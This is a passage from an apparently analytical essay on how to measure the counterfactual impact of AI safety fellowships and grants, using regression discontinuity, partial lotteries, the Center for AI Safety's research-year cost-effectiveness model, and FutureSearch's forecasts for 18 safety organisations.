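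The method assumes that applicants just above and just below the funding line hardly differ, and there is good evidence that panels can't rank applicants finely. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian study that simulated what different reviewers would have decided. Of the 620 funded grants, 59% were rejected in some simulations, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications were funded in every one. Scores still carry information, though. Among 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference had rejected, Wang found that those with the best average scores later earned more citations than a random draw. An evaluator can therefore treat narrow losers as equal to narrow winners, but can't treat all rejected applicants that way.

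Frontier Economics adds that the funder must have followed its scores strictly, and that the result holds only near the cut-off. If staff raised some applicants' scores to get them funded, the two groups differ in whatever led staff to favour those applicants. An evaluator can check for this by seeing whether scores bunch just above 70 and whether the two groups had similar records before they applied.

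### Two studies of narrow losers

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this design to study the main Dutch grant programme for young scientists, which had given €2.4 billion to 3,660 people since 2000. Its early-career grant was worth €250,000, and a strict threshold in the review scores determined who received it. The researchers ranked applicants by their distance from the threshold in each competition, then compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

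| Later outcome | Just lost | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ in this way, which supports the view that the grant caused the gap. Although the grant advanced people's careers, the researchers found no jump at the threshold in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two.

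Losers applied less often for the next grant, but this explains only part of their disadvantage. By the figures in the table, 25% of the losers who applied won, compared with 44% of the winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, compared with 26% of the winners. In a later exchange in the Dutch economics journal ESB, one side called it wrong and harmful to conclude that the problem would disappear if losers applied more often, and wanted the funder to stop treating an earlier grant as a sign of quality.

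Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. They compared 561 narrow winners, whose grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, with 623 near misses. Among those who stayed active in the NIH system, the near misses published as many papers as the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most-cited 5% of their field and year, against 13.3% for the winners. But narrowly missing a grant also raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points.

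An evaluator who followed only the people still in the field might conclude that rejection improves research. The three researchers checked whether the rejected applicants did better only because the weaker ones had dropped out. They removed the funded applicants with the lowest share of hit papers until both groups had shrunk equally, and the rejected applicants still did better. Even so, a safety funder that wants to enlarge the field would care more about the people who left, so it should count everyone who applied.

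Neither study found that winning a grant improved the measured research of applicants near the funding cutoff. This may not apply to AI safety, where a rejected applicant may have no university post to fall back on.

### The proposal for AI safety fellowships

A specialist's 2026 audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison group, and proposed building one by regression discontinuity. Most of these programmes reject a large majority of applicants and already have their scores. An evaluator would compare applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff, looking mainly at whether they work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and also at whether they have published. Employers and papers are mostly public, so the evaluation would not require a survey or any change to how the programmes run.

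Applicants gave their data for an admissions decision, not a study of careers, so the auditor would ask past applicants for consent. If that isn't possible, a programme would document its legitimate interest in the study, as data protection law allows. It would also replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. Future application forms could include a tick box for consent to this use.

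Cohorts are small, so the evaluator would pool several programmes. If the pool were still too small, the evaluator would compare admitted applicants with near misses directly, without fitting lines to outcomes on each side of the cutoff. This is easier but needs a narrow band of scores, because any difference in ability between the two groups would be counted as an effect of the programme.

Others who discussed the proposal worried that a programme could run the analysis privately and share it only if the result was flattering. They recommended publishing the outcome definitions and analysis plan beforehand, and having applicants looked up by someone who doesn't know who was admitted. This would also guard against an error in the public record. Programmes often list their fellows online, so a fellow's career is easier to trace than a rejected applicant's. Suppose 40% of each group work in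 the field. If searchers found 95% of those fellows but only 80% of those near misses, the groups would appear to differ by six points.

### Objections and replies

MATS, the best known of the fellowships, does not admit people by a single score. A MATS staff member said that its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that MATS cannot make them take anyone. A hiring manager added that even panels with written scores may not agree about what they are scoring. One of his own hiring rounds failed because the panellists had different ideas of a strong candidate, and the final score did not show this disagreement.

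If mentors rank their candidates, an evaluator could get round some of this by comparing the last person each mentor chose with the first one passed over, then combining the results across mentors, much as Bol and colleagues combined separate competitions. Where a score influences the decision without determining it, she can use a *fuzzy* version of the design, as Wang, Jones and Wang did, which divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in the chance of admission. The fuzzy design needs a larger sample. In an example from the World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a cutoff that raises the chance of treatment by 60 percentage points instead of 100 increases the required sample about 2.7 times.

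A staff member at ML4Good pointed out that some programmes have a fixed standard and no fixed number of places. The comparison still works for these programmes, because the standard is a cut-off. The staff member's more serious objection was that most of the value may come from the top few participants. ML4Good runs its bootcamps mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who it expects will often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three.

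The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. Even if they are, the programme may still add more through them than through marginal applicants. If a top participant's work is worth 100 and has a 90% chance of happening anyway, while a marginal participant's is worth 5 and has a 50% chance, the programme adds 10 through the first and 2.5 through the second. Regression discontinuity would detect only the 2.5. That is the right figure for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but it could badly mislead a funder deciding whether to close the programme.

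Rejected applicants may also find support elsewhere. Wang, Jones and Wang checked this in a worldwide database of grants and found that their near misses had not raised more from other funders than the winners had. In AI safety, where rejected applicants can join a rival fellowship, the comparison measures what MATS adds beyond their next-best option. This is what a donor choosing between fellowships wants to know, but it would understate what all the fellowships achieve together. Suppose 30% of near misses would enter the field without any fellowship and 45% would with a rival one. If two-thirds of them join a rival, MATS is compared with a baseline of 40% rather than 30%.

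Some participants in the discussion wanted to go further and admit one round of strong applicants by lottery. The MATS staff member objected that every cohort matters because there may be only a few years before AI matches people at most work. He said a lottery would admit slightly weaker fellows, wasting the time of the best mentors, who are scarcer than good fellows. The results would also take 6 to 18 months to arrive, and he doubted they would change much beyond helping funders compare fellowships with other uses of money.

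The auditor answered that a retrospective study doesn't require randomising anyone or making any cohort worse, so short timelines are a reason to do one. The information could also matter more than he suggested. According to the auditor, Kairos, one of the 17 organisations, had just raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people.

### How many applicants it takes

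Small samples are a harder problem than most of these objections. *Power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. To compare two equal groups in which shares *a* and *b* reach some outcome, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (b − a)²,

where *m* is the average of *a* and *b*. A rise from 30% to 50% takes about 93 people in each group, and a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 390. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample because the difference in the denominator is squared.

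These numbers are for a lottery. A cut-off needs a larger sample, because everyone above it has both a high score and a place on the programme, which makes their effects hard to separate. If ρ is the correlation between having a place and the score, the sample must be 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) gives a factor of 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve centred on the cut-off. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) gives 4 if scores are spread evenly. Both figures assume that straight lines fit the data. Evaluators seldom trust that assumption far from the cut-off, so they drop distant cases. Mathematica's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, which uses data from four published studies, gives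 a factor of between 9 and 17 when they do.

| Design | People per group to detect a rise from 30% to 50% | From 40% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 93 | 390 |
| Cut-off, scores in a bell curve around it | 260 | 1,070 |
| Cut-off, scores evenly spread | 370 | 1,550 |
| Cut-off, dropping cases far from it | 840 to 1,580 | 3,500 to 6,600 |

LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so it would need about 60 cohorts to reach even 840 participants. Pooling programmes makes the study barely possible. If the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 is right, one year's intake could be enough to detect a rise of 20 points. Detecting a rise of ten points might take two or three years' intake from every programme in the field, and people who attended two programmes would complicate the count.

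The Alignment Project funded 60 proposals and turned down 41 others on its shortlist. Even if a lottery had decided which ones to fund, the official would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%. With a cut-off instead of a lottery, the chance drops to about 22%, even using the most favourable sample-size factor, 2.75. For comparison, *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) cites a review of education studies in which the median sample was about 1,000 and the smallest was 185.

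Researchers in other fields often go ahead with too few cases. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 64 analyses in political science and found that only 22% had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of a rise from 40% to 50%. A funder may misread "no significant effect" as "no effect". If half of the Alignment Project's 60 teams and 40% of the other 41 were still working on alignment in 2030, the estimated gain would be ten points, with a range from a ten-point loss to a 30-point gain. The official should report that range, which rules out very little.

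### Jobs that someone else would have filled

Even a study with thousands of cases would not show whether funded applicants had displaced those who just missed. Suppose ten fellows and ten near misses compete for ten safety jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get five jobs. The fellowship makes its fellows more attractive to employers, so they get seven and the near misses get three. An evaluator would compare 70% with 30% and report a gain of 40 points, although the field still has ten researchers and part of that gap is the near misses' loss. Displacement may also have inflated the measured gain from the Dutch grants, because the narrow winners' extra €180,000 came from competitions that the narrow losers could also enter.

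Besides asking managers about the runner-up soon after each hire, an evaluator can collect figures employers already have, such as how long vacancies stay open, how often they readvertise a post and how many people apply for each. Long vacancies and failed searches would suggest that good candidates are scarce and that a new one therefore adds to the field.

Suppose a pooled study finds 20 extra hires for every 100 fellows, and managers answer as follows about those 20 posts.

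| What the manager would have done | Posts | What the programme added |
|---|---|---|
| Hired an equally good runner-up | 10 | Nothing in this post |
| Left the post empty for another six months | 6 | Three years of work in all |
| Hired someone clearly weaker | 4 | A better researcher in each post |

The fellowship's estimated effect is then three years of work and four improved appointments, rather than 20 hires. What happens to the runners-up also matters, because the field loses those who give up on safety work but not those who take another safety job. Managers can also estimate what it would have cost to find the same person without the fellowship, which would show how much programmes save them on screening.

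For grants, the people to ask are other funders. Before the Alignment Project's backers pooled their money, each could have listed the shortlisted proposals it would have paid for alone. If the Stanford proposal had appeared on three lists, the official would know that the team probably had not needed the joint fund. She could also ask those three backers what they funded with the money they saved, because the pooled fund's real effect may have been on those projects. The lists would be most reliable if the backers wrote them before they knew one another's choices.

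### Drawing lots among tied proposals

A funder can arrange a better comparison in advance with a *partial lottery*, as described by Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* Reviewers first set aside the clearly fundable and clearly unfundable proposals, and the funder draws lots among the rest. The winners and losers of the draw then differ only by luck.

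Funders have mostly adopted lotteries for other reasons. The British Academy introduced one for its small research grants in 2022 to reduce assessors' workload and the influence of unconscious bias. It extended the trial to a seed-funding scheme in 2024, and two independent academics are helping it analyse the results. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most funders, including the European Research Council, draw among all proposals above a minimum standard. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) lists several of the same funders but describes the usual practice as a draw among only the middle group, so actual rules may vary.

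If the funder draws lots among all proposals above the minimum standard, a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one. But only this kind of draw can show what funding does for the strongest applicants, because a draw limited to the middle group leaves them out.

Owen and Varian worked out how much a partial lottery helps. They call it a tie-breaker design and cite a student aid programme in Nebraska, where the top group received money, the bottom group did not and chance decided for those in between. If the funder supports half of all applicants, scores are evenly spread and straight lines fit, then drawing lots for a share Δ of applicants around the middle makes the study

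1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as a plain cut-off. The last column below applies this to a rise from 30% to 50%.

| Share of applicants in the draw | Efficiency compared with a plain cut-off | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 370 |
| One-third | 1.6 | 230 |
| Half | 2.3 | 160 |
| All | 4 | 93 |

The funder can therefore learn about the effect of its grants without leaving its best applicants to chance. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2024) found a similar trade-off in data on social services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Varying each person's chance of receiving help could often keep 90% of the benefit of serving the neediest first, while measuring the average effect with less than twice the sample of a full randomised trial. This partly answers the objection that lotteries waste scarce time, because the draw mostly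 decides between applicants the panel could hardly rank anyway. A programme could also give applicants who lose the draw a certificate stating that they met the standard, as one participant in the fellowship discussion suggested, though this might help their careers and so shrink the difference the evaluator is trying to measure.

The Alignment Project could have funded the best 40 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, rejected the weakest 21, and drawn lots for the last 20 awards among the remaining 40. One round would then have given 20 winners and 20 losers to compare. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes 93 applicants per group, so the official would need five such rounds, or five funders willing to run the same draw and record the same outcomes.

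Stafford and colleagues show how slow such a comparison can be when the outcome takes years to appear and only funded projects count. They planned a trial of a related question, whether lotteries choose better research than panels do, using a large British health funder as an example. The trial would need 264 funded studies from 1,320 applications. Collecting them would take more than seven years, and the final results would arrive after about 17 years. They advise funders to collaborate and to choose outcomes that appear early. A safety funder could, for example, check whether people are still working in the field after 18 months.

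## Models and forecasts of the world without the grant

Rejected applicants show what happened to people who didn't get the money, but the UK AISI official will rarely have enough of them. She could instead make a numerical estimate of what would have happened without the grant. Alumni do this informally when they guess what they would have published without a fellowship, and so do reviewers when they value a grant and not just the project it paid for. A model splits the estimate into parts that other people can dispute one at a time, and a forecast adds a date and a test for checking it.

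### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) is an early attempt at such a model. The Center, a non-profit, wanted to compare ways of drawing machine learning researchers into safety work, so it modelled three of its own programs: the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest for finding hidden triggers (*trojans*) that make an AI model misbehave, and a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

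The model's unit is the *quality-adjusted research year*, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work, 2,000 hours, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of her productivity, done now, on adversarial robustness, which is about making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The modellers convert all other work into this unit with weights. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's as a tenth of one. Trojans research counts ten times as much as robustness research. Each year of delay takes 20% off the value of the work. A participant's career is then worth

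scientist weight × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

where the integral runs over 60 years. The modellers work this out with the programme and without it, and the difference, added up over all participants, is the benefit.

They illustrate the arithmetic with a made-up programme that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers and gives each a 1% chance of working on robustness for 60 years instead of on something irrelevant. Before the discount and other adjustments, the programme produces 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars.

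For the real programmes the Center reported these results, along with two hypothetical grants for comparison.

| Option | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| A talented scientist on trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A talented doctoral student on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

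The scientist produces 84 QARYs in one year because the modellers assume that she is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant. Multiplying these gives 100, which the discount and a small allowance for productivity reduce to 84. The social ranks first mainly because it cost about $15 per person, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the contest. Professors also made up a large share of the people at the two conference events.

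### Changing one assumption

The model's baseline is a guess about what participants would have worked on anyway. For the contest, the modellers assumed that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were already working on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and that the other half worked on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They then assumed that the contest moved 2% of everyone's later research to trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. The gain is only 0.1 because half of the work that moved would have been about trojans anyway.

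If the share already working on trojans is *b*, the lasting gain in relevance is

0.02 × 9.9 × (1 − b),

and the gain during the contest itself also shrinks in proportion to 1 − b. So one can vary *b* and scale the published result. (This treats engineers, whose research the modellers assumed would not change afterwards, like everyone else.)

| Share of contestants who would have worked on trojans anyway | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1m | Rank among the five options |
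|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52 | 780 | 3rd |
| 50% (the Center's assumption) | 26 | 390 | 3rd |
| 80% | 10 | 160 | 4th |
| 90% | 5 | 80 | 4th |
| 98% | 1 | 16 | 5th |

The contest becomes less cost-effective than the funded scientist once *b* passes about 78%. That is plausible for a contest about trojans, since people who already study them are the most likely to enter. However, the modellers assumed that the scientist would have done nothing relevant without the money, which favours the grant. If she too had a 50% chance of working on trojans anyway, her year would yield about 85 QARYs per million dollars, and the contest would remain more cost-effective until *b* reached 89%.

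The order of the three events is more reliable. Almost nine-tenths of the social's modelled benefit would have to be wrong for it to equal the workshop's, and the same is true of the workshop's benefit compared with the contest's. A wrong guess about the baseline could change the order, but only if it affected one event much more than another.

Other inputs affect the estimate more. When the Center modelled a hypothetical prize for research on keeping AI systems from seeking power, which it gave a relevance of 100, the benefit rose from 26 QARYs to 490 even though the prize cost $15,000 less. Relevance explains only a tenfold rise. The rest would follow if the modellers had assumed that almost nobody was already working on the topic. They acknowledge that a programme's estimated benefit could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of which research matters.

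The discount rate matters less for ranking these events, because all three aim to change research immediately. It matters a great deal when a funder compares them with courses for students, who may not start research for eight years. At the Center's rate, a research year today is worth six research years eight years from now. For someone who expects better AI models to make later safety research more useful, and values each year's work 20% above the previous year's, a research year today is worth less than a quarter of one eight years from now.

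### What the modellers and their critics said

The Center for AI Safety said that most of its model's assumptions were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", which staff then adjusted to fit together. It wanted the results to inform its decisions without settling them, and warned that the model ignores ways in which programmes affect one another. It estimated the shift in participants' research by asking people who knew the programmes, and called this "not a robust method" for such an important input. For the future, it recommended comparing participants' research before and after the programmes with that of a control population, which is the evidence the model substitutes for.

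Critics concentrated on the social event. One read the published code and found that it implied about half a QARY per attendee, which seemed a lot for one event, especially as the modellers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The figure is less extreme than it seems because the model counts a professor's time tenfold, so half a QARY is about two and a half weeks of a professor's work moved from something irrelevant to robustness. But nobody had checked whether any professor shifted even that much work.

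Another critic couldn't tell why the people the Center consulted believed their own numbers, and thought the model did little for outsiders beyond reporting those people's intuitions. One of the modellers replied that the ranking didn't depend heavily on those intuitions. The modellers estimated that the events' effects on research differed only about twofold, while their costs per participant differed about twentyfold. The critic was not satisfied, because the twofold difference was one of the intuitions. If a workshop changed a hundred times as many careers as a social, the ranking would reverse.

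I think the critic is right about the results, but the model is still useful. If a funder says that a social event shifts 2% of later research, rather than that it is "probably worth it", a colleague can look up what the guests published next and dispute the estimate.

### Forecasts for 18 organisations

In late July 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch published *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, which covers 18 open proposals for AI safety work with funding goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million. For each proposal, the company's AI system estimated the probability of a stated outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, gave part of the money, or filled the remaining gap. These forecasts can be tested later against what happens. FutureSearch sells the tool, so the exercise also serves as advertising.

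A forecaster can confuse the effect of a grant with the quality of the projects that donors choose. Suppose half of all proposals are strong, and would succeed 60% of the time with a grant and 50% without. The others are weak, and would succeed 20% of the time with a grant and 10% without. If a donor funds 90% of the strong proposals and 10% of the weak ones, 56% of funded projects and 14% of unfunded projects will succeed. A forecaster who only compared these rates would see a gap of 42 percentage points, although each grant raises the chance of success by 10. The other 32 points are a selection effect. FutureSearch therefore told its system to estimate what the donation itself would change, including how other donors might react.

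Because of that last point, the zero column describes a world in which this donor gives nothing but others can still step in.

| Organisation and outcome | No money | Part | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart Research: two unaffiliated safety actors build on or cite its new research | 37% | 47% ($200,000) | 59% ($820,000) |
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US sign its statements | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1m) |
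| GPAI Policy Lab: one outside body uses, pilots or cites its work on proving how a model was trained | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% ($2.47m) |
| Timaeus: two unaffiliated safety actors use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% ($150,000) | 49% ($589,000) |
| Tarbell Center: official proceedings cite journalism it supported, twice | 78% | 79% ($50,000) | 81% ($171,000) |

Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, warned in its 2025 proposal that its funding would run out, but the forecaster found it still operating with about four staff, so a new grant would affect its scale rather than its survival. By these estimates, the first $200,000 adds ten percentage points, at $20,000 a point, and the remaining $620,000 adds twelve, at about $52,000 a point. A donor with several good options might give only the first $200,000.

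The Timaeus case shows that the research behind a forecast can be useful even if the probability is wrong. After writing its proposal in 2024, Timaeus merged into Resolution, a large new alignment non-profit. According to FutureSearch's published rationale, $589,000 moved the forecast by only three points because Timaeus was no longer short of money. A funder needs to know about this change in the applicant's finances before it decides, and can use the information without a probability.

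### Why the measured outcome may not be the impact

FutureSearch chose outcomes by asking whether a named outside actor would put something at stake, on the public record, by relying on work the organisation produced after 1 August 2026. Mentions on social media and passing citations would not count. The reasoning was that influential people rarely stake anything on work they consider useless. Adapting this question to each proposal let the company compare advocacy, journalism and technical research on one scale, but it left out projects the question didn't fit, such as a community space.

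Requiring a public record changes what the forecasts measure. Transluce makes tools for examining how AI models behave, and the forecaster believed that many AI companies and government institutes already used them privately. The outcome required two of them to say so in an official evaluation. The probability of this rose from 21% to 31% with full funding, mainly because the money would help Transluce push for fuller disclosure. The ten-point increase could therefore come from companies disclosing tools they already use. For the AI Futures Project, the date requirement excluded the organisation's two best-known publications, so any influence they had after August 2026 would not count.

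The choice of threshold also affects how much a grant seems to matter. The Tarbell Center is already likely to get two official citations, so extra money can hardly raise the probability. If the threshold had been 20 citations, the same grant might have raised the probability much more. The company warned readers not to rank worth by the size of the gain, but for other reasons: the outcomes differ in impact, and the sums requested differ in size.

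The estimated chances of success with and without the grant are also uncertain. For three of the proposals, the company asked Claude Code, an off-the-shelf AI agent, to estimate the chance of success without money. Claude's estimates were 55% for ControlAI, 28% for GPAI Policy Lab and 25% for Transluce, while the company's system had estimated 39%, 11% and 21%. Claude mistakenly accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, but it found that the head of GPAI Policy Lab sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law, which the company's system had missed. The two estimates for that lab differed by 17 percentage points, slightly more than the 16 points that $2.47 million was supposed to add.

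### Only one branch comes true

Suppose a donor gives Apart Research the whole $820,000, and by the end of 2028 two outside groups have built on its work. Anyone can then score the 59% forecast. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score here is (1 − 0.59)², or about 0.17, and a perfect score is 0. The 37% and 47% forecasts are for worlds that never occurred, so no evidence will ever show whether they were right.

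A forecaster who had said 57% without the grant and 59% with it would get the same score as FutureSearch, 0.17, although she thought the grant added two points and FutureSearch thought it added 22. The score measures only the accuracy of the forecast with the grant, while the donor needs to know the difference between the two forecasts. If the donor gives nothing, only the forecast without the grant can be scored, so the difference still can't be tested.

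Adding more proposals doesn't remove this problem, because we still see each one only with funding or only without it. Filling all 18 requests would cost about $15.8 million and, by the company's estimates, raise the expected number of successes from 5.9 to 8.5. But if nobody filled any of them, the number of successes could easily fall anywhere from about two to ten by chance, even if every forecast were perfect and the outcomes were independent. Eight successes in 2028 would therefore be consistent with the funding having worked as forecast or having had no effect.

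FutureSearch says its system has done better than other AI agents on thousands of other questions, which is some reason to trust its estimates. That record is weaker evidence that the system can estimate the effect of funding, because a forecaster can be very good at judging which organisations will do well but poor at judging what a grant changes.

### What a record of forecasts can teach

A funder learns more if it records forecasts for every serious proposal before it decides, including the ones it rejects. Reviewers would estimate each project's probability of success with the grant and without it. A few years later, the funder can score the with-grant forecasts on the projects it funded and the without-grant forecasts on those it rejected. If rejected projects that were given a 30% chance of success without the grant succeed 60% of the time, the reviewers have been underestimating how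 often projects succeed without the funder's money.

The funder should also ask for forecasts about events that come sooner. For example, reviewers could estimate the chance that a team, if rejected, will raise at least half of the money elsewhere within a year. This forecast bears directly on additionality, and the funder can check the outcome for every rejected team. Suppose the Alignment Project's reviewers had put that chance at 30% for each of the 41 shortlisted teams that received no grant. If they were right, between seven and 18 of the teams would probably raise that much. If 25 did, that would be a clear warning that the fund had been paying for work that others were willing to support.

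Panels choose stronger teams, which are also more likely to find other money. Reviewers could therefore predict accurately how rejected teams do without a grant, yet greatly underestimate how funded teams would have done without one. A lottery among tied proposals would fix this, because chance would decide which of them were funded. The funder could then compare the average gain its reviewers had predicted for those proposals with the actual difference between winners and losers. With 20 of each, that difference would be uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, so the funder would need several rounds to distinguish a predicted gain of 22 points from a predicted gain of 2.

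Even without a draw, dated forecasts would save later evaluators from guessing, as Sempere had to, what a fund expected of its grants. The funder has to define each branch precisely, for example as "this fund pays at least £300,000 by March", because a team that gets half the money from somebody else matches neither forecast.

The cost of producing forecasts is no longer much of an obstacle. FutureSearch spent $57 on its 54 forecasts, and at that rate a pair of forecasts for each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications would cost about $1,700. Paying staff to choose outcomes worth forecasting, and to check years later which had happened, would cost much more.
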